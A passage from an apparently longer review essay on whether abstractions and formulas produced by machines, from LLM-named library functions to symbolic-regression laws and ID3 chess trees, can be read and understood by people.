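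Readers can understand an abbreviation like `cnt` because they already know the word and can fill in the missing letters, but a placeholder such as `fn_42` is more like a single letter and gives no such help. A reader who does not remember what `fn_42` does has to go back to its definition wherever other code uses it. A comment next to the definition would not help much in those other places. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about logic programs, where an invented relation without a meaningful name is hard to understand and reuse.

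These findings do not depend on whether labels account for all of a symbolic model's readability. They show that names help people who already have the concepts. A study of programmers reading code for counting or testing prime numbers cannot show whether a good name would help someone new to the concept.

### Words that people had to learn or invent

A label can help people learn categories even when it is meaningless at first. In *Language Is Not Just for Talking* (2007), Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland taught people to distinguish aliens to approach from aliens to avoid. After each answer, all participants learned whether they were right, and some also received a nonsense word for that kind of alien. The word gave them no extra information, but the participants who received it learned the categories faster. In a further experiment, a non-verbal association did not have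 the same benefit.

If this holds more widely, the lack of an existing word is not a serious obstacle in itself. People could give an invented abstraction a new name, and the name might help them learn the concept. But the participants saw many examples and received feedback on each one. Someone reading a library can produce examples by running a function, but they can find out whether they have applied the concept to the right things only by checking against the world.

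People also coin terms when they need them. In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (2021), William McCarthy and colleagues paired participants to build towers out of blocks. One person could see the target and wrote instructions for the other, who placed the blocks. At first the instructions mostly described individual blocks. As the same towers came up repeatedly, the instructions became shorter and referred to larger structures, a change that resembles library learning.

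The person who coined a name had usually spelled out the steps to the builder before, and could add more detail if the builder made a mistake. Both participants could also see the blocks, so the name referred to something they already had in common. Readers of a learned library, by contrast, have only the definition and whatever the function does when they run it.

Sam Acquaviva and colleagues removed most of this back-and-forth in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2022). They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One person worked out the rule from examples and explained it in writing. A second person had to apply it to a new grid using only that explanation. The second person succeeded on the large majority of the puzzles, although many of the rules had no established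 name.

The result supports the idea that people can pass on an unnamed abstraction by combining words they already know. But the puzzles rely on familiar ideas such as objects, colours, symmetry and counting. The explanations in Acquaviva and colleagues' study also came from people who had understood the rule and could choose features that another person would notice. A machine that compresses its programs has no comparable sense of what its readers will find natural.

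### Rules that seem convincing

Readers who cannot test a rule may judge it by how plausible it sounds. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish being able to apply a rule from finding it plausible. Their extreme example is a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but implausible to anyone who knows about the weather.

In one study, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments comparing pairs of machine-learned rules about films, traffic accidents, poisonous mushrooms and the quality of living in cities. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they tended to prefer longer ones. They also usually preferred rules containing conditions that seemed relevant, such as an Academy Award in a rule about good films. The main exception to this was traffic accidents.

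In an unfamiliar domain, a system that chooses rules for their brevity may therefore not choose the ones that people find most convincing. People also would not know which conditions should matter, so an important rule might look no better than an accidental one. They might not use statistics about the rules well either. When Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how often each film rule was correct and how many films it covered, the accuracy affected which rules participants preferred, but the number of films did not. This suggests that people could prefer a rule that happens to be right about a handful of cases to a slightly less accurate rule with far more evidence behind it.

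### From a few rules to a library

The definitions in the logic experiments contained between two and eight rules, and the sessions lasted up to about an hour. Reading a large library would be a different kind of task. The students in Osnabrück took about five minutes to study, apply and name their first relation. At that rate, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to get through the 20,000 or so lemmas that LEGO-Prover accumulated. The students became faster with practice, but they were reading about a single family tree, and a lemma can be much harder to understand than a relation such as "grandfather".

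A reader who misunderstands one function in a library may also misunderstand every function that uses it. In the family-tree experiment, a mistake about `p1` could affect only the definition on the screen. The two studies with layered definitions gave mixed results. The three-move strategy made people's play worse, but learning to merge first made sorting easier. Neither study went beyond a few layers, so they cannot show how quickly misunderstandings would build up in a library with dozens of layers.

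Short sessions may also underestimate what readers can achieve. A student with 20 minutes and no stake in a fictitious chemistry has little reason to persist, whereas a scientist might spend years on an important discovery, consult colleagues and run new experiments. Calculus takes years to learn, so an hour with beginners would be a poor test of its readability. The studies also use small definitions, which are probably easier to read than whole libraries, and this would bias the results in the opposite direction. It is not clear which error is larger.

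None of these experiments compared people given a written definition with people given a neural representation of the same regularity. Metagol's rules helped students who had failed to learn the relation from examples, but those students might also have learned from further examples, if well chosen, or from pictures of what activates a direction in a network. To measure the advantage of a written definition, researchers would need to give both groups the same amount of time and test them on the same new cases.

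## Tests of language models as readers and namers of unnamed code

Language models also read learned libraries, and testing them costs much less than testing people. A model can attempt hundreds of tasks with the same functions under different names, so researchers can measure how much the names affect its performance. Language models now also do much of the naming, which researchers did in earlier systems. A person or another model may look only at the model-written name before using a function.

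### How LILO named the vowels

In each cycle of Grand and colleagues' LILO system, a language model receives an English description of a task, a list of the available functions and some solved examples, and proposes programs. LILO runs the programs to test whether they solve the task, then searches for more solutions by trying combinations of functions, much as DreamCoder does. Next, Stitch factors out the code that recurs in the solutions. Stitch usually needs only seconds on one processor, so LILO can rebuild the whole library in every cycle and drop functions that proved to be poor choices. Finally, a language model writes a name and a short description for each abstraction.

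The vowel fragment, `fn_42`, came from tasks about editing words. The request for a name came with examples like these, where `text` stands for the word that the program edits:

```
fn_42 = (or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))

if there is vowel replace that with s     (fn_43 text 's' fn_42)
if there is consonant add s after that    (fn_49 's' (not fn_42) text)
```

LILO used the resulting name, `vowel_regex`, in its requests for later names. The code the model received for `fn_51` therefore contained `(not vowel_regex)` instead of `(not fn_42)`, and the model named that function `replace_consonant_with_substring`. Taken literally, `(not vowel_regex)` would also match a digit or a hyphen, so "consonant" is accurate only if every character in the text is a lower-case letter. A small inaccuracy in one name can carry over to others in this way.

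The naming was easy in these examples because the task descriptions already contained the word "vowel", which is probably also why a language model had written the five vowels into the solutions. Grand and colleagues attribute the model's success on these tasks mainly to its prior knowledge of concepts such as vowels and consonants. A search without that knowledge would have to consider 26⁵ combinations of letters, or about 12 million. Stitch found the repetition by itself, but the concept came from people's vocabulary. In an unfamiliar domain, no task description would contain the right word.

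### How much the names helped

To measure the effect of the names, Grand and colleagues ran LILO without its search through combinations of functions, so that only the language model solved tasks. They compared a version with named abstractions, a version with anonymous ones, and the same language model without a library. The tasks were editing text, reasoning about scenes of simple objects, and drawing graphics. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved across three runs, with the best run in brackets.

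| Tasks | No library | Anonymous abstractions | Named abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.13 (90.00) | 53.20 (59.40) | 62.93 (63.80) |
| Scenes | 88.67 (90.29) | 85.76 (93.20) | 88.03 (94.17) |
| Graphics | 32.13 (41.44) | 21.02 (45.05) | 21.02 (30.63) |

On text editing, anonymous abstractions lowered the average by 22.93 points, and names recovered 9.73 of those points, or about 42%. Grand and colleagues report a fall of 30.60 points, but that is the difference between the best runs. Their figures for scenes (2.91 points) and graphics (11.11 points) match the falls in the averages.

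The text-editing result is the clearest of the three. For scenes, the differences between the averages were much smaller than the variation between runs. For graphics, the anonymous version's standard deviation was almost as large as its average, so three runs are too few to show whether names helped or hurt. The experiment also dates from 2023. Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote the programs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the names. Current models might do much better with functions that have meaningless names, such as `fn_42`.

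Grand and colleagues suggest that replacing familiar code with anonymous functions obfuscated it. On inspecting the results, they found that the model struggled to use these functions in suitable places. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They froze each library and gave it to a search procedure that receives no language and does not use names. On text editing, the procedure solved 22.00% of the test tasks with the primitives alone and 50.73% with the library from the anonymous version. The abstractions were therefore useful, even though the language model did worse with them than without a library.

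This is a problem for the idea that useful abstractions will also be readable. A search procedure can benefit from a function by trying it, but a reader has to know when it applies. Names gave the language model some of that knowledge, but it still solved more text-editing tasks without a library than with a named one.

The complete system, with its search restored, did best in all three domains, but its lead on text editing was small. It averaged 77.07% there, compared with 76.60% for the language model with the same search and no library. Grand and colleagues did not test the complete system with anonymous abstractions, so its results do not show how much the names contributed.

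Some of the names were also poor. In the graphics library, the model gave two polygon-drawing functions names that describe how they move and rotate the pen but don't mention polygons. It correctly described one function as increasing an angle at each step, then repeated the idea where it was ambiguous or wrong. It described another function as doubling a length that stays the same. Grand and colleagues think such errors may explain why names did not improve the average for graphics.

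### Naming relations in logic programs

*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* tested naming more directly. The researchers wrote rules about family relations, arithmetic and co-authors, replaced some of the relations' names with placeholders, and asked seven language models to restore them. Each model made three suggestions and then chose one. Of 26 placeholders, GPT-4o and o3-mini each named 25 correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash named 21, Command R+ named 19, Llama 3.2 and Falcon3 each named 14, and FalconMamba named one.

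The models could often infer a missing name from the names that remained. Given the grandparent rule with `h0` in place of "parent", six of the seven restored it. A rule for the least common multiple of two numbers was harder. It applies `G` to the numbers, finds their greatest common divisor, and applies `H` to the two results. The least common multiple is the product divided by the greatest common divisor, so `G` is multiplication and `H` is division, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini recognised this.

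Three of the seven models mistakenly called the relation "is a divisor of" some version of "divisible by", which is the reverse relation. Twelve is divisible by 4, but it is not a divisor of 4. When four of the models scored the suggested names, they also failed to recognise the correct one, so having models check one another's names may not catch errors they share. Fourteen human judges gave the correct name the highest score, but eight of them also gave full or half marks to the looser name "ancestor" for the parent relation.

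The researchers acknowledge that the rules were simple and that the models might have seen similar ones in training. They added one new example, a set of rules about travelling by road that a logic-learning system had produced. The system had invented a relation for a familiar idea, that a road or a one-way street leads directly from one place to another. GPT-5 called the relation `direct_connection`, and two other models called it `is_connected`. The researchers accepted both names, although "connected" could suggest that travel is possible in both directions.

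The method failed on a real collection of rules about chemical structures. The researchers hid the names of 24 relations and judged the results from GPT-4o and o3-mini unsuccessful, though they said a chemist would have to decide whether the suggested names were meaningful. GPT-4o recognised benzene, but it called anthracene `fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping` and phenanthrene `fused_aromatic_tricycles_adjacent`. Both molecules have three joined benzene rings, which form a straight line in anthracene and a bent one in phenanthrene. The suggested names describe the three rings but barely indicate the difference in shape.

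### When no word fits

In all these tests, the researchers knew a correct name for the code. If no such name exists, a model can reuse a familiar word, describe the code, or make up a new term.

A familiar word is the riskiest choice of name. In the earlier example, the y in `(in y 4 6 9 11)` is a reading from an unfamiliar instrument. A language model would very likely name the function `thirty_day_month`, because the list is well known as the months with thirty days. A reader who accepted the name would conclude, without basis, that y can never be 13 and that a reading of 2 needs separate treatment. A reader who saw only `fn_1` would at least know that they did not know what it meant. McDermott saw this danger in wishful mnemonics, and a language model can produce them for a whole library at once.

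An accurate description of the code is safer. The names for the two chemicals and the polygon functions are of this kind. They can help a reader trace a function or predict its output without studying every line, but they add nothing to the definition, so they cannot help anyone identify what the function stands for. Some descriptions are too general to help much. Falcon3's name for the greatest common divisor, `CustomOperation`, would fit almost any function.

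Using a made-up term for a concept asserts nothing false about it. The term might also help readers learn the concept, as the nonsense words for aliens did, if they had examples and feedback too. But the term would be useful only if the concept were, and inventing a useful concept would be harder than naming it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the invention of concepts that a system's designers did not specify as an unresolved challenge.

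A wrong familiar word plausibly misleads readers more than a placeholder does, but the evidence is indirect. LILO's graphics results compare placeholders with a mixture of good and bad names, and the two averages are identical. A proper test would give similar readers the same code with correct names, wrong names or placeholders.

### A game with the wrong words

Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Baba in Wonderland*, made part of this comparison by giving language models misleading words. They used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player pushes blocks of text around to form the rules of the game. While the blocks spell WALL IS STOP, for example, nothing can pass through a wall, and breaking up the sentence lets objects through. The researchers replaced the 12 words for properties with unrelated ones and left everything else unchanged:

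```
original    BABA IS YOU        ROCK IS PUSH    WALL IS STOP
changed     BABA IS STRANGE    ROCK IS GROW    WALL IS EAT
```

The language model had to write a program that predicted the game's next state after any move. It received no explanation of the words, so it could learn what GROW meant only by observing what happened to things with this property. The researchers tested four systems for writing and revising such programs, all based on GPT-5.4. Two of them, WorldCoder and the researchers' own system Alice, explored the game themselves. In a separate test, Alice, GIF-MCTS and CWM learned from a fixed set of recorded moves and then had to predict the results of moves in new levels. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct predictions. The figures in brackets count each kind of change only once, so common moves do not dominate them.

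| System | Original words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder, exploring | 92.0 (86.2) | 56.8 (19.8) |
| Alice, exploring | 99.3 (99.2) | 98.2 (97.3) |
| GIF-MCTS, recorded moves | 86.6 (79.9) | 70.4 (62.8) |
| CWM, recorded moves | 96.2 (92.8) | 82.6 (73.4) |
| Alice, recorded moves | 100.0 (100.0) | 95.6 (93.2) |

WorldCoder's sharp drop is partly due to the test's rules. Its run ended after 57 calls to the language model because it failed 15 times to find an acceptable revision for one observation. When Seo and colleagues let it continue to 100 calls, it reached 86.9% (75.5%). Most of the figures also come from single runs, but every system did worse with the unrelated words.

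Alice lost the least accuracy because it relied heavily on evidence. It accepted a revised program only if the program explained the latest observation and everything the previous version had explained. When a revision failed this check, Alice showed the language model some of the cases the revision got wrong. Alice needed more calls when the words were misleading. With the original words, it needed 26 calls while exploring and 22 with recorded moves. With the unrelated words, it used all 100 allowed calls in both tests.

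In one example, Baba pushes a rock, which pushes a piece of jelly. Alice's program predicted this correctly because Alice had inferred that GROW meant "can be pushed". The programs from GIF-MCTS and CWM also contained code for pushing, but they did not apply it to things with the property GROW. Similarly, someone reading an invented abstraction can know the concept but fail to recognise it in the code.

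Seo and colleagues did not test placeholders such as `p1` and `p2`, so the experiment does not show how the systems would have done with no meaningful words at all. An unrelated word such as GROW removes a helpful clue and adds a misleading one, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. An unfamiliar domain might be easier in one way, because a neutral placeholder would not suggest a wrong answer. But it would be harder in other ways, because the model would have less prior knowledge to use. The game still had familiar nouns such as "rock" and "wall", and its hidden properties were things like being pushed, which the language model already understood. The model may also have read about the game, which is well known, and "BABA IS STRANGE" could have reminded it of the original.

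### Clean code with the wrong rules

Seo and colleagues warn that a program can have clean source code and still contain the wrong rules, and Alice produced an example. In the game, an OPEN object and a SHUT object both disappear when they meet, but Alice's program applied this rule mainly when the player moved one of them. When a block of text pushed an open star into a shut wall, the program wrongly left both in place. A person could read the collision code and find it sensible, because only someone who knows the game or tests the program on that move would notice the missing case.

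In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write programs that predict what happens in text-based environments, including mazes, household tasks and an online shop. They point out that many different programs can reproduce the same records, from tables of past events to compact sets of rules, and that a program that reproduces its training records perfectly "may still fail on new episodes". They therefore accept a repair only if it improves predictions on separate records. This makes memorisation less likely, but it cannot reveal an error that none of the records would expose.

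The language model that writes such programs also names their parts, so an abstraction may never be without a name. One of PatchWorld's programs had a variable called `walls_visible`, which recorded the walls around the player in a maze. An early version lost this information whenever a wall blocked a move. The name described the variable's intended contents well, so a reader might not have checked whether the variable actually held them.

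Bai and colleagues also compared these programs with a neural network that predicts the next observation directly. The network matched the wording of the observations better, scoring 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the simpler version of PatchWorld. But an agent that used PatchWorld's predictions to choose its actions succeeded in 76.4% of episodes on average, compared with 63.5% for one that used the network's. This suggests that written programs can be more useful than neural predictions, although the comparison is uneven because the network was a fairly small language model and a much larger one wrote the programs. The comparison also doesn't measure how well people can read the programs.

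More recent experiments come closer to a setting without helpful words. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, gave language models games with no instructions and had them write their theories of each game as programs. In one collection, ARC-AGI-3, the player sees only a grid of coloured squares. The researchers scored the models by comparing how many actions they took with how many first-time human players needed. On the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% when it wrote programs and 58.8% when it kept its theory in prose. Checking was important here too. In one game, an unchecked revision improved the program's predictions for the current level but reduced its agreement with past observations from 97.7% to 65.2%.

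Another collection, DiG-bench, presents each game as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. The player has to discover the rules and how to win. At its middle reasoning-effort setting, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games by itself and 19 with Schema. At the highest setting, it won 19 by itself and all 21 with Schema. Evidently a strong language model can work out the rules of a small game that has almost no vocabulary, and can write them down well enough to use them.

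These scores measure how well the models play, and a program can support good play even if nobody can read it. People could also work out the hidden rules. Zeng and colleagues report that, according to the benchmark's creators, at least one person solved each game on their first attempt.

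## Equations found by machine where no theory existed

Scientists have used computers to look for equations in measurements that no theory explains. Unlike a game, a living cell has no author who can state its rules. The usual method is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits numerical data. Such a search may not build a library, but each formula it finds is a written definition, like an invented abstraction. A few of these formulas matched nothing that people already knew.

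### Length against error

In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer adjusts its numbers. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The program starts with random combinations of variables, constants and operations, keeps the ones that fit best, changes them or swaps parts between them, and repeats this many times.

A good fit is not enough. Suppose someone drops a stone and measures that it has fallen 5.0, 19.4, 44.3 and 78.3 metres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. With t for the time in seconds, a search might return these formulas:

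| Formula | Symbols | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 36.75 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 16.3 × t | 3 | 10.6 |
| 4.9 × t × t | 5 | 0.15 |
| a + t × (b + t × (c + d × t)) | 13 | 0 |

With the right values for a, b, c and d, the longest formula passes exactly through all four measurements, but only because it fits their errors too. It predicts a fall of 395 metres after ten seconds. The five-symbol formula predicts 490, which is correct if air resistance is ignored. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) call a sudden improvement like the one at five symbols a "cliff". Their program, later named Eureqa, returns about ten formulas, each the most accurate for its length, and a person chooses among them. In all their experiments, the formula at the cliff was an exact law of physics.

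A newer program by Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues makes a similar trade with a description-length rule, which scores a formula by how much it compresses the data. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, Guimerà considers this criterion free of arbitrary choices. But the researchers set the program's initial bias toward each operation by counting how common it is in Wikipedia's equations, so that bias comes from subjects people have already described.

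Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also found that above a certain level of noise, the program never recovered the equation that had generated the data, because many others fitted equally well. A physicist might reject some of these because they conflict with established theory. An unfamiliar domain would have no such theory, and a person could easily read one of the formulas without knowing that others fitted the data just as well.

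### The double pendulum

Schmidt and Lipson tested Eureqa on a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, but its total energy stays nearly constant. They tracked the pendulum with a camera and gave the program the two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and the speeds at which they changed, ω₁ and ω₂. After about 30 hours on 32 processor cores, it found the formula for the energy. With all the constants set to 1, the formula is:

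```
ω₁² + ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − cos θ₁ − cos θ₂
```

A search for expressions that stay constant can return trivial ones, such as x − x + 4.56. Lipson said in Science News' *Software Scientist* that an early version returned the number 42. He and Schmidt therefore required a formula to predict how the variables change in relation to one another. Suppose a point at x = 3, y = 4 moves a short way around a circle, so that x falls by 0.04 while y rises by 0.03. Near that point, a small change in x changes x² + y² by 6 times as much, and a small change in y changes it by 8 times as much. To keep the expression constant, x must fall by 8/6 of the amount y rises, which matches the measured changes. The expression x − x + 4.56 predicts no such ratio, because it stays constant however x and y change.

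Schmidt and Lipson said their program had found its laws without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They prove that for systems with more than two variables, the published test would give every formula a perfect score. They infer that the program used a different test, and show that this test follows from known laws of mechanics. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment. If they are right, the program had more help than Schmidt and Lipson claimed, and a biologist could not assume that the same test would pick out meaningful laws of cells.

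The researchers' choice of data also affected which law the program found. For a single pendulum, the program found the equation of a circle from positions alone. With velocities it found the energy, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law. When the double pendulum's data came only from fast, chaotic swings, the program found the conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true at those speeds because gravity has little effect.

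When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine from the available operations, their program produced the expression ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴ for the single pendulum. Physicists can recognise the last two terms as an approximation to a cosine. Someone new to mechanics might take them for two separate effects, and would have no reason to expect the formula to fail for large swings.

Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that people still have to justify such equations and give "words to their meaning". Part of this work can be systematic. They simulated double pendulums with different masses and lengths and had the program search for formulas for the constants. The number 19.6 appeared in the results whatever the masses and lengths were, and it is twice 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. Readers who had never heard of gravity could at least learn from this that something outside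 the pendulum stayed the same.

### Two equations from a bacterium

Lipson then invited other scientists to send him data. One of them was Gürol Süel, a biologist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, who had measured how quantities inside single bacterial cells rise and fall. Communications of the ACM's *Deep Data Dives Discover Natural Laws* reports that Eureqa found two "very simple, very elegant" invariants in his data that accurately predicted new data. But neither Süel nor the program's creators knew what the invariants meant.

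In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), Lipson said of the equations, "We don't know what they mean", and added that the researchers could not publish an equation without explaining it. Süel said they had thought they understood the equations, then realised that perhaps they did not. He still expected simple principles to emerge eventually.

This is the clearest known case of a short, successful formula that experts could not interpret. Süel knew the measurements because he had collected them himself, but he lacked a concept that would connect them the way "energy" connects the angles and speeds of a pendulum. Without it, he could use the equations to predict what a cell would do but could not say why they worked.

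The accounts do not print Süel's equations, so it is impossible to check how simple they were or how far beyond the original data they held. The accounts also disagree about them. Communications of the ACM describes data on metabolism, while Science News describes data on the genetics of cell division and growth, and mentions a single equation that was simpler than one Süel had devised himself. Radiolab also simplified the pendulum experiment, telling listeners that the program had produced F = ma when the paper's main result was the formula for energy.

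Lipson and Schmidt tried to automate the interpretation of the new equations by having a computer compare them with equations from textbook biology. This could work if the new equations restated known biology in an unusual form, but the textbook might contain nothing to match them with if they expressed a new concept.

Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*, published about four years after the pendulum experiment, quotes Lipson as saying that the researchers had struggled for three years. It adds that he "may have just recently discovered the answer", but does not give it. In 2015, Proto still wrote that Eureqa sometimes found equations its users could not explain, but did not mention Süel as an example. No known publication presents or explains his two equations.

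That does not prove none exists, because researchers do not always credit the program. In 2017, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo used their own program to study what makes cells divide. They had not yet published the program and expected reviewers to reject an answer from an algorithm. According to Quanta Magazine, they therefore repeated the analysis by testing hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, and reported only that version in 2018.

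### New formulas that people could interpret

The cell-division formula was much easier to interpret than Süel's equations. It multiplies a cell's size by how hard its neighbours squeeze it, and it predicted division ten times as accurately as size or any other single measurement. Biologists already knew both quantities, and their product has units of energy, which gives biologists a physical idea to investigate. The formula does not show what inside the cell responds to this energy.

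Astrophysicists have had similar successes. Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a neural network on a simulation of dark matter, the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. The network predicted how much denser than average the matter was around each clump. They then used symbolic regression to find formulas for separate parts of the network, which together gave:

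```
overdensity = C1 + e / (C2 + C3 × M)
e = the sum, over nearby clumps, of (C4 + m) / (C5 + (C6 × r)^C7)
```

Here M is the mass of the clump, m and r are the mass and distance of a neighbour, and C1 to C7 are constants fitted to the data. A physicist can see that heavy, close neighbours contribute most, as they would if gravity had drawn the matter together. Quanta Magazine reports that the formula fitted the simulation better than the existing one designed by people. Cranmer and colleagues also found that it was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data, an advantage that does not depend on anyone understanding the formula.

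The standard estimate of a galaxy cluster's mass uses Y, a measure of how the cluster's hot gas changes the microwave radiation passing through it. Digvijay Wadekar and colleagues (2023) used symbolic regression to find a replacement for Y, which was Y × (1 − A × c), where A is a constant and c measures how concentrated the gas is towards the centre. For large clusters, this reduced the scatter in the estimated masses by about 20 to 30 per cent.

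The researchers explained the correction by noting that the cores of clusters vary more than their outskirts. A cluster with very concentrated gas gets more of its signal from the unreliable core, so it makes sense to reduce the estimate. Their explanation uses knowledge about clusters that is not in the formula, but they knew where to look because the formula contained a single new term, a quantity astronomers could already measure.

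These new formulas used mass, distance, pressure and gas concentration, all familiar quantities that people had supplied. Specialists who knew those quantities explained how they fitted together. These cases match the philosopher Robert Crease's comment to Physics World in 2009 that such algorithms could advance science "within an already-understood horizon". But Süel's equations show that even familiar quantities do not guarantee an explanation.

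### Inventing the quantities too

AI-Newton, a system You-Le Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, defines new physical quantities and uses them in later laws. It starts with concepts such as position, length and time, but not mass or energy. From noisy data from simulated mechanics experiments, it worked out those concepts and rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

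One of its definitions assigns each ball a number according to how far the ball stretches a particular spring when hanging from it at rest. People recognise this number as a measure of mass, but someone who had never heard of mass could follow the procedure and get the same value. Unlike a label such as `k7`, the definition gives people a way to find out which things a machine's concept applies to.

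AI-Newton's best-known concepts all have human counterparts because its experiments come from mechanics. It may also have defined intermediate quantities that physicists have no name for, as DreamCoder did in its physics library. AI-Newton's published rediscoveries do not show whether people could learn a useful concept from it that is new to physics.

### A clear formula for the wrong law

Extracting a formula from a neural network can also produce nonsense. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. They then trained it further on examples of the forces acting on the planets, and used symbolic regression to find formulas for the forces it predicted. The formulas bore little resemblance to Newton's law of gravitation and differed between samples of solar systems.

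These formulas were short enough to trace, and a person could calculate a force from any of them. The researchers knew the formulas were wrong because they knew the right law. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody could make that comparison, but scientists could still fit formulas to several samples and check whether the formulas agreed. Disagreement would be a warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the formulas were right, since every sample could share the same bias.

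The method can also succeed. Cranmer and other colleagues trained a network on 30 years of real data about planets and moons, and symbolic regression then gave Newton's law of gravitation. Because they already knew Newton's second and third laws of motion, they could design the network to obey them, which left it little room to represent the forces in an arbitrary way.

### Microbes and markets

Recent work on microbial growth comes closer to a subject without a settled theory. Sun, Kičiatovas and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering data‐driven microbial growth models with symbolic regression*, point out that many competing models can fit the same observations. Their method steers the search towards formulas that biologists can interpret. On existing *E. coli* data, it favoured a linear form and Monod's equation, which biologists have used since the 1940s. In Monod's equation, growth speeds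 up with the supply of a nutrient and then levels off. Steering the search this way makes the resulting formulas easier to read, but it probably also makes rediscovering known equations more likely.

*Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) reports less familiar patterns in microbial growth, including "double ramp-ups", in which growth apparently accelerates twice. The term is descriptive, like the names that language models gave to chemical structures, and it describes the curve accurately. Biologists can use it to look for the same pattern in other cultures, but it doesn't explain what the microbes are doing when their growth accelerates the second time.

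An abstract on a University of Cambridge website describes a search for formulas for implied variance, a measure of the price swings that traders in financial options expect, and a comparison of the results with a widely used formula for accuracy and simplicity. A trader who only wants a good fit can use such a formula without interpreting it. Another University of Cambridge abstract reports that very small models for classifying cells in microscope images reached about 98% of the accuracy of neural networks and similar black-box models. Such small models would give readers much less to trace with little loss of accuracy, though biologists already knew the images and categories.

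### What a two-line model leaves out

Süel and colleagues had also published a model of bacteria that they had worked out themselves, and this one is easy to interpret. When *Bacillus subtilis* runs short of food, most cells turn into spores, but a few start taking in DNA from their surroundings. The model describes this switch with the concentrations of two proteins, ComK and ComS. With K and S for the concentrations, and a₁ to b₂ for constants, it is:

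```
rate of change of K = a₁ + a₂K² / (a₃ + K²) − K / (1 + K + S)
rate of change of S = b₁ / (1 + b₂K⁵) − S / (1 + K + S)
```

*Distilling identifiable and interpretable dynamic models from biological data* uses these equations as the known answer in a test of equation-finding methods. They show how much a reader could learn from a formula of this size, though they are not the two equations that Eureqa found.

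If a program had produced these equations and nobody knew what K and S were, a reader could still trace every operation and work out that K promotes its own production, up to a limit, and suppresses the production of S. In the last term of the first line, S slows the loss of K. When K is 1, for example, K disappears at a rate of 1/2 if S is 0 and 1/4 if S is 2.

The reader could also *predict* what happens next from any pair of values, but predicting the long run is harder. Some equations of this type have no exact solution (Slate, 2013), so even an expert may have to calculate the behaviour step by step on a computer. The predictions are reliable only under conditions like those the data came from. For example, nothing in the pendulum formula without a cosine would show that it fails for large swings.

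To *identify* what the equations describe, the reader needs to know that K and S are proteins and that a surge in K marks the cells that take in DNA. Biologists have names for these quantities, but the equations do not contain those names. The reader might recognise the feedback loop in the first line from other subjects, such as engineering or economics. This partial identification could suggest useful experiments.

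Biologists explain why S slows the loss of K by referring to a third protein, MecA, which helps to break down ComK but can be occupied by ComS. *Data‐Driven Identification of Rational Nonlinear Dynamics in Biochemical Networks* describes MecA as "unmeasured", and neither equation has a symbol for it. A reader might suspect from the shared expression 1 + K + S that K and S compete for something, but biologists had to study the cell itself to find out what.

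## Machine-made results in chess endgames, proofs and optics

In chess, the rules are complete, everyone can see where the pieces stand, and a computer can work out the correct result when few pieces are left. Nothing is unmeasured, unlike in the bacterial equations, where the protein MecA was. Every symbol in an algebraic proof has an agreed meaning, and physicists know the parts of an optical experiment well. Machines have nevertheless produced results in these fields that experts could read and check but not understand, so the difficulty lay in the ideas rather than the notation.

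### A correct tree that chess experts could not follow

In the late 1970s, Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. A person describes each chess position by answering a fixed list of questions about it, called attributes, and labels it with its result. ID3 picks the question whose answers best separate the results, divides the positions by their answers, and repeats this with each group until all its positions have the same result. Michie (1982) describes tests with patterns from the ending of king and rook against king and knight. Masters recognise these patterns easily, but Michie considered them effectively impossible to program by hand.

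People could not always learn such patterns from the trees that ID3 built. Michie later described one that it had built from every position in one ending. The tree was always right and ran efficiently, but chess experts could not understand it. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* quotes a passage from Quinlan in which Michie says there were no scattered "glimmers of sense", "just a total blackout". Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, mentions a similar case from the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, where a table of 48 rules was correct and effective but completely opaque.

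These readers were experts, and the rules were about a game they knew. They could have traced any single position through the tree and predicted its result, but they could not identify what a branch stood for. ID3 had selected the questions for their statistical value, not because they belonged to the same chess idea.

### Splitting an ending into named parts

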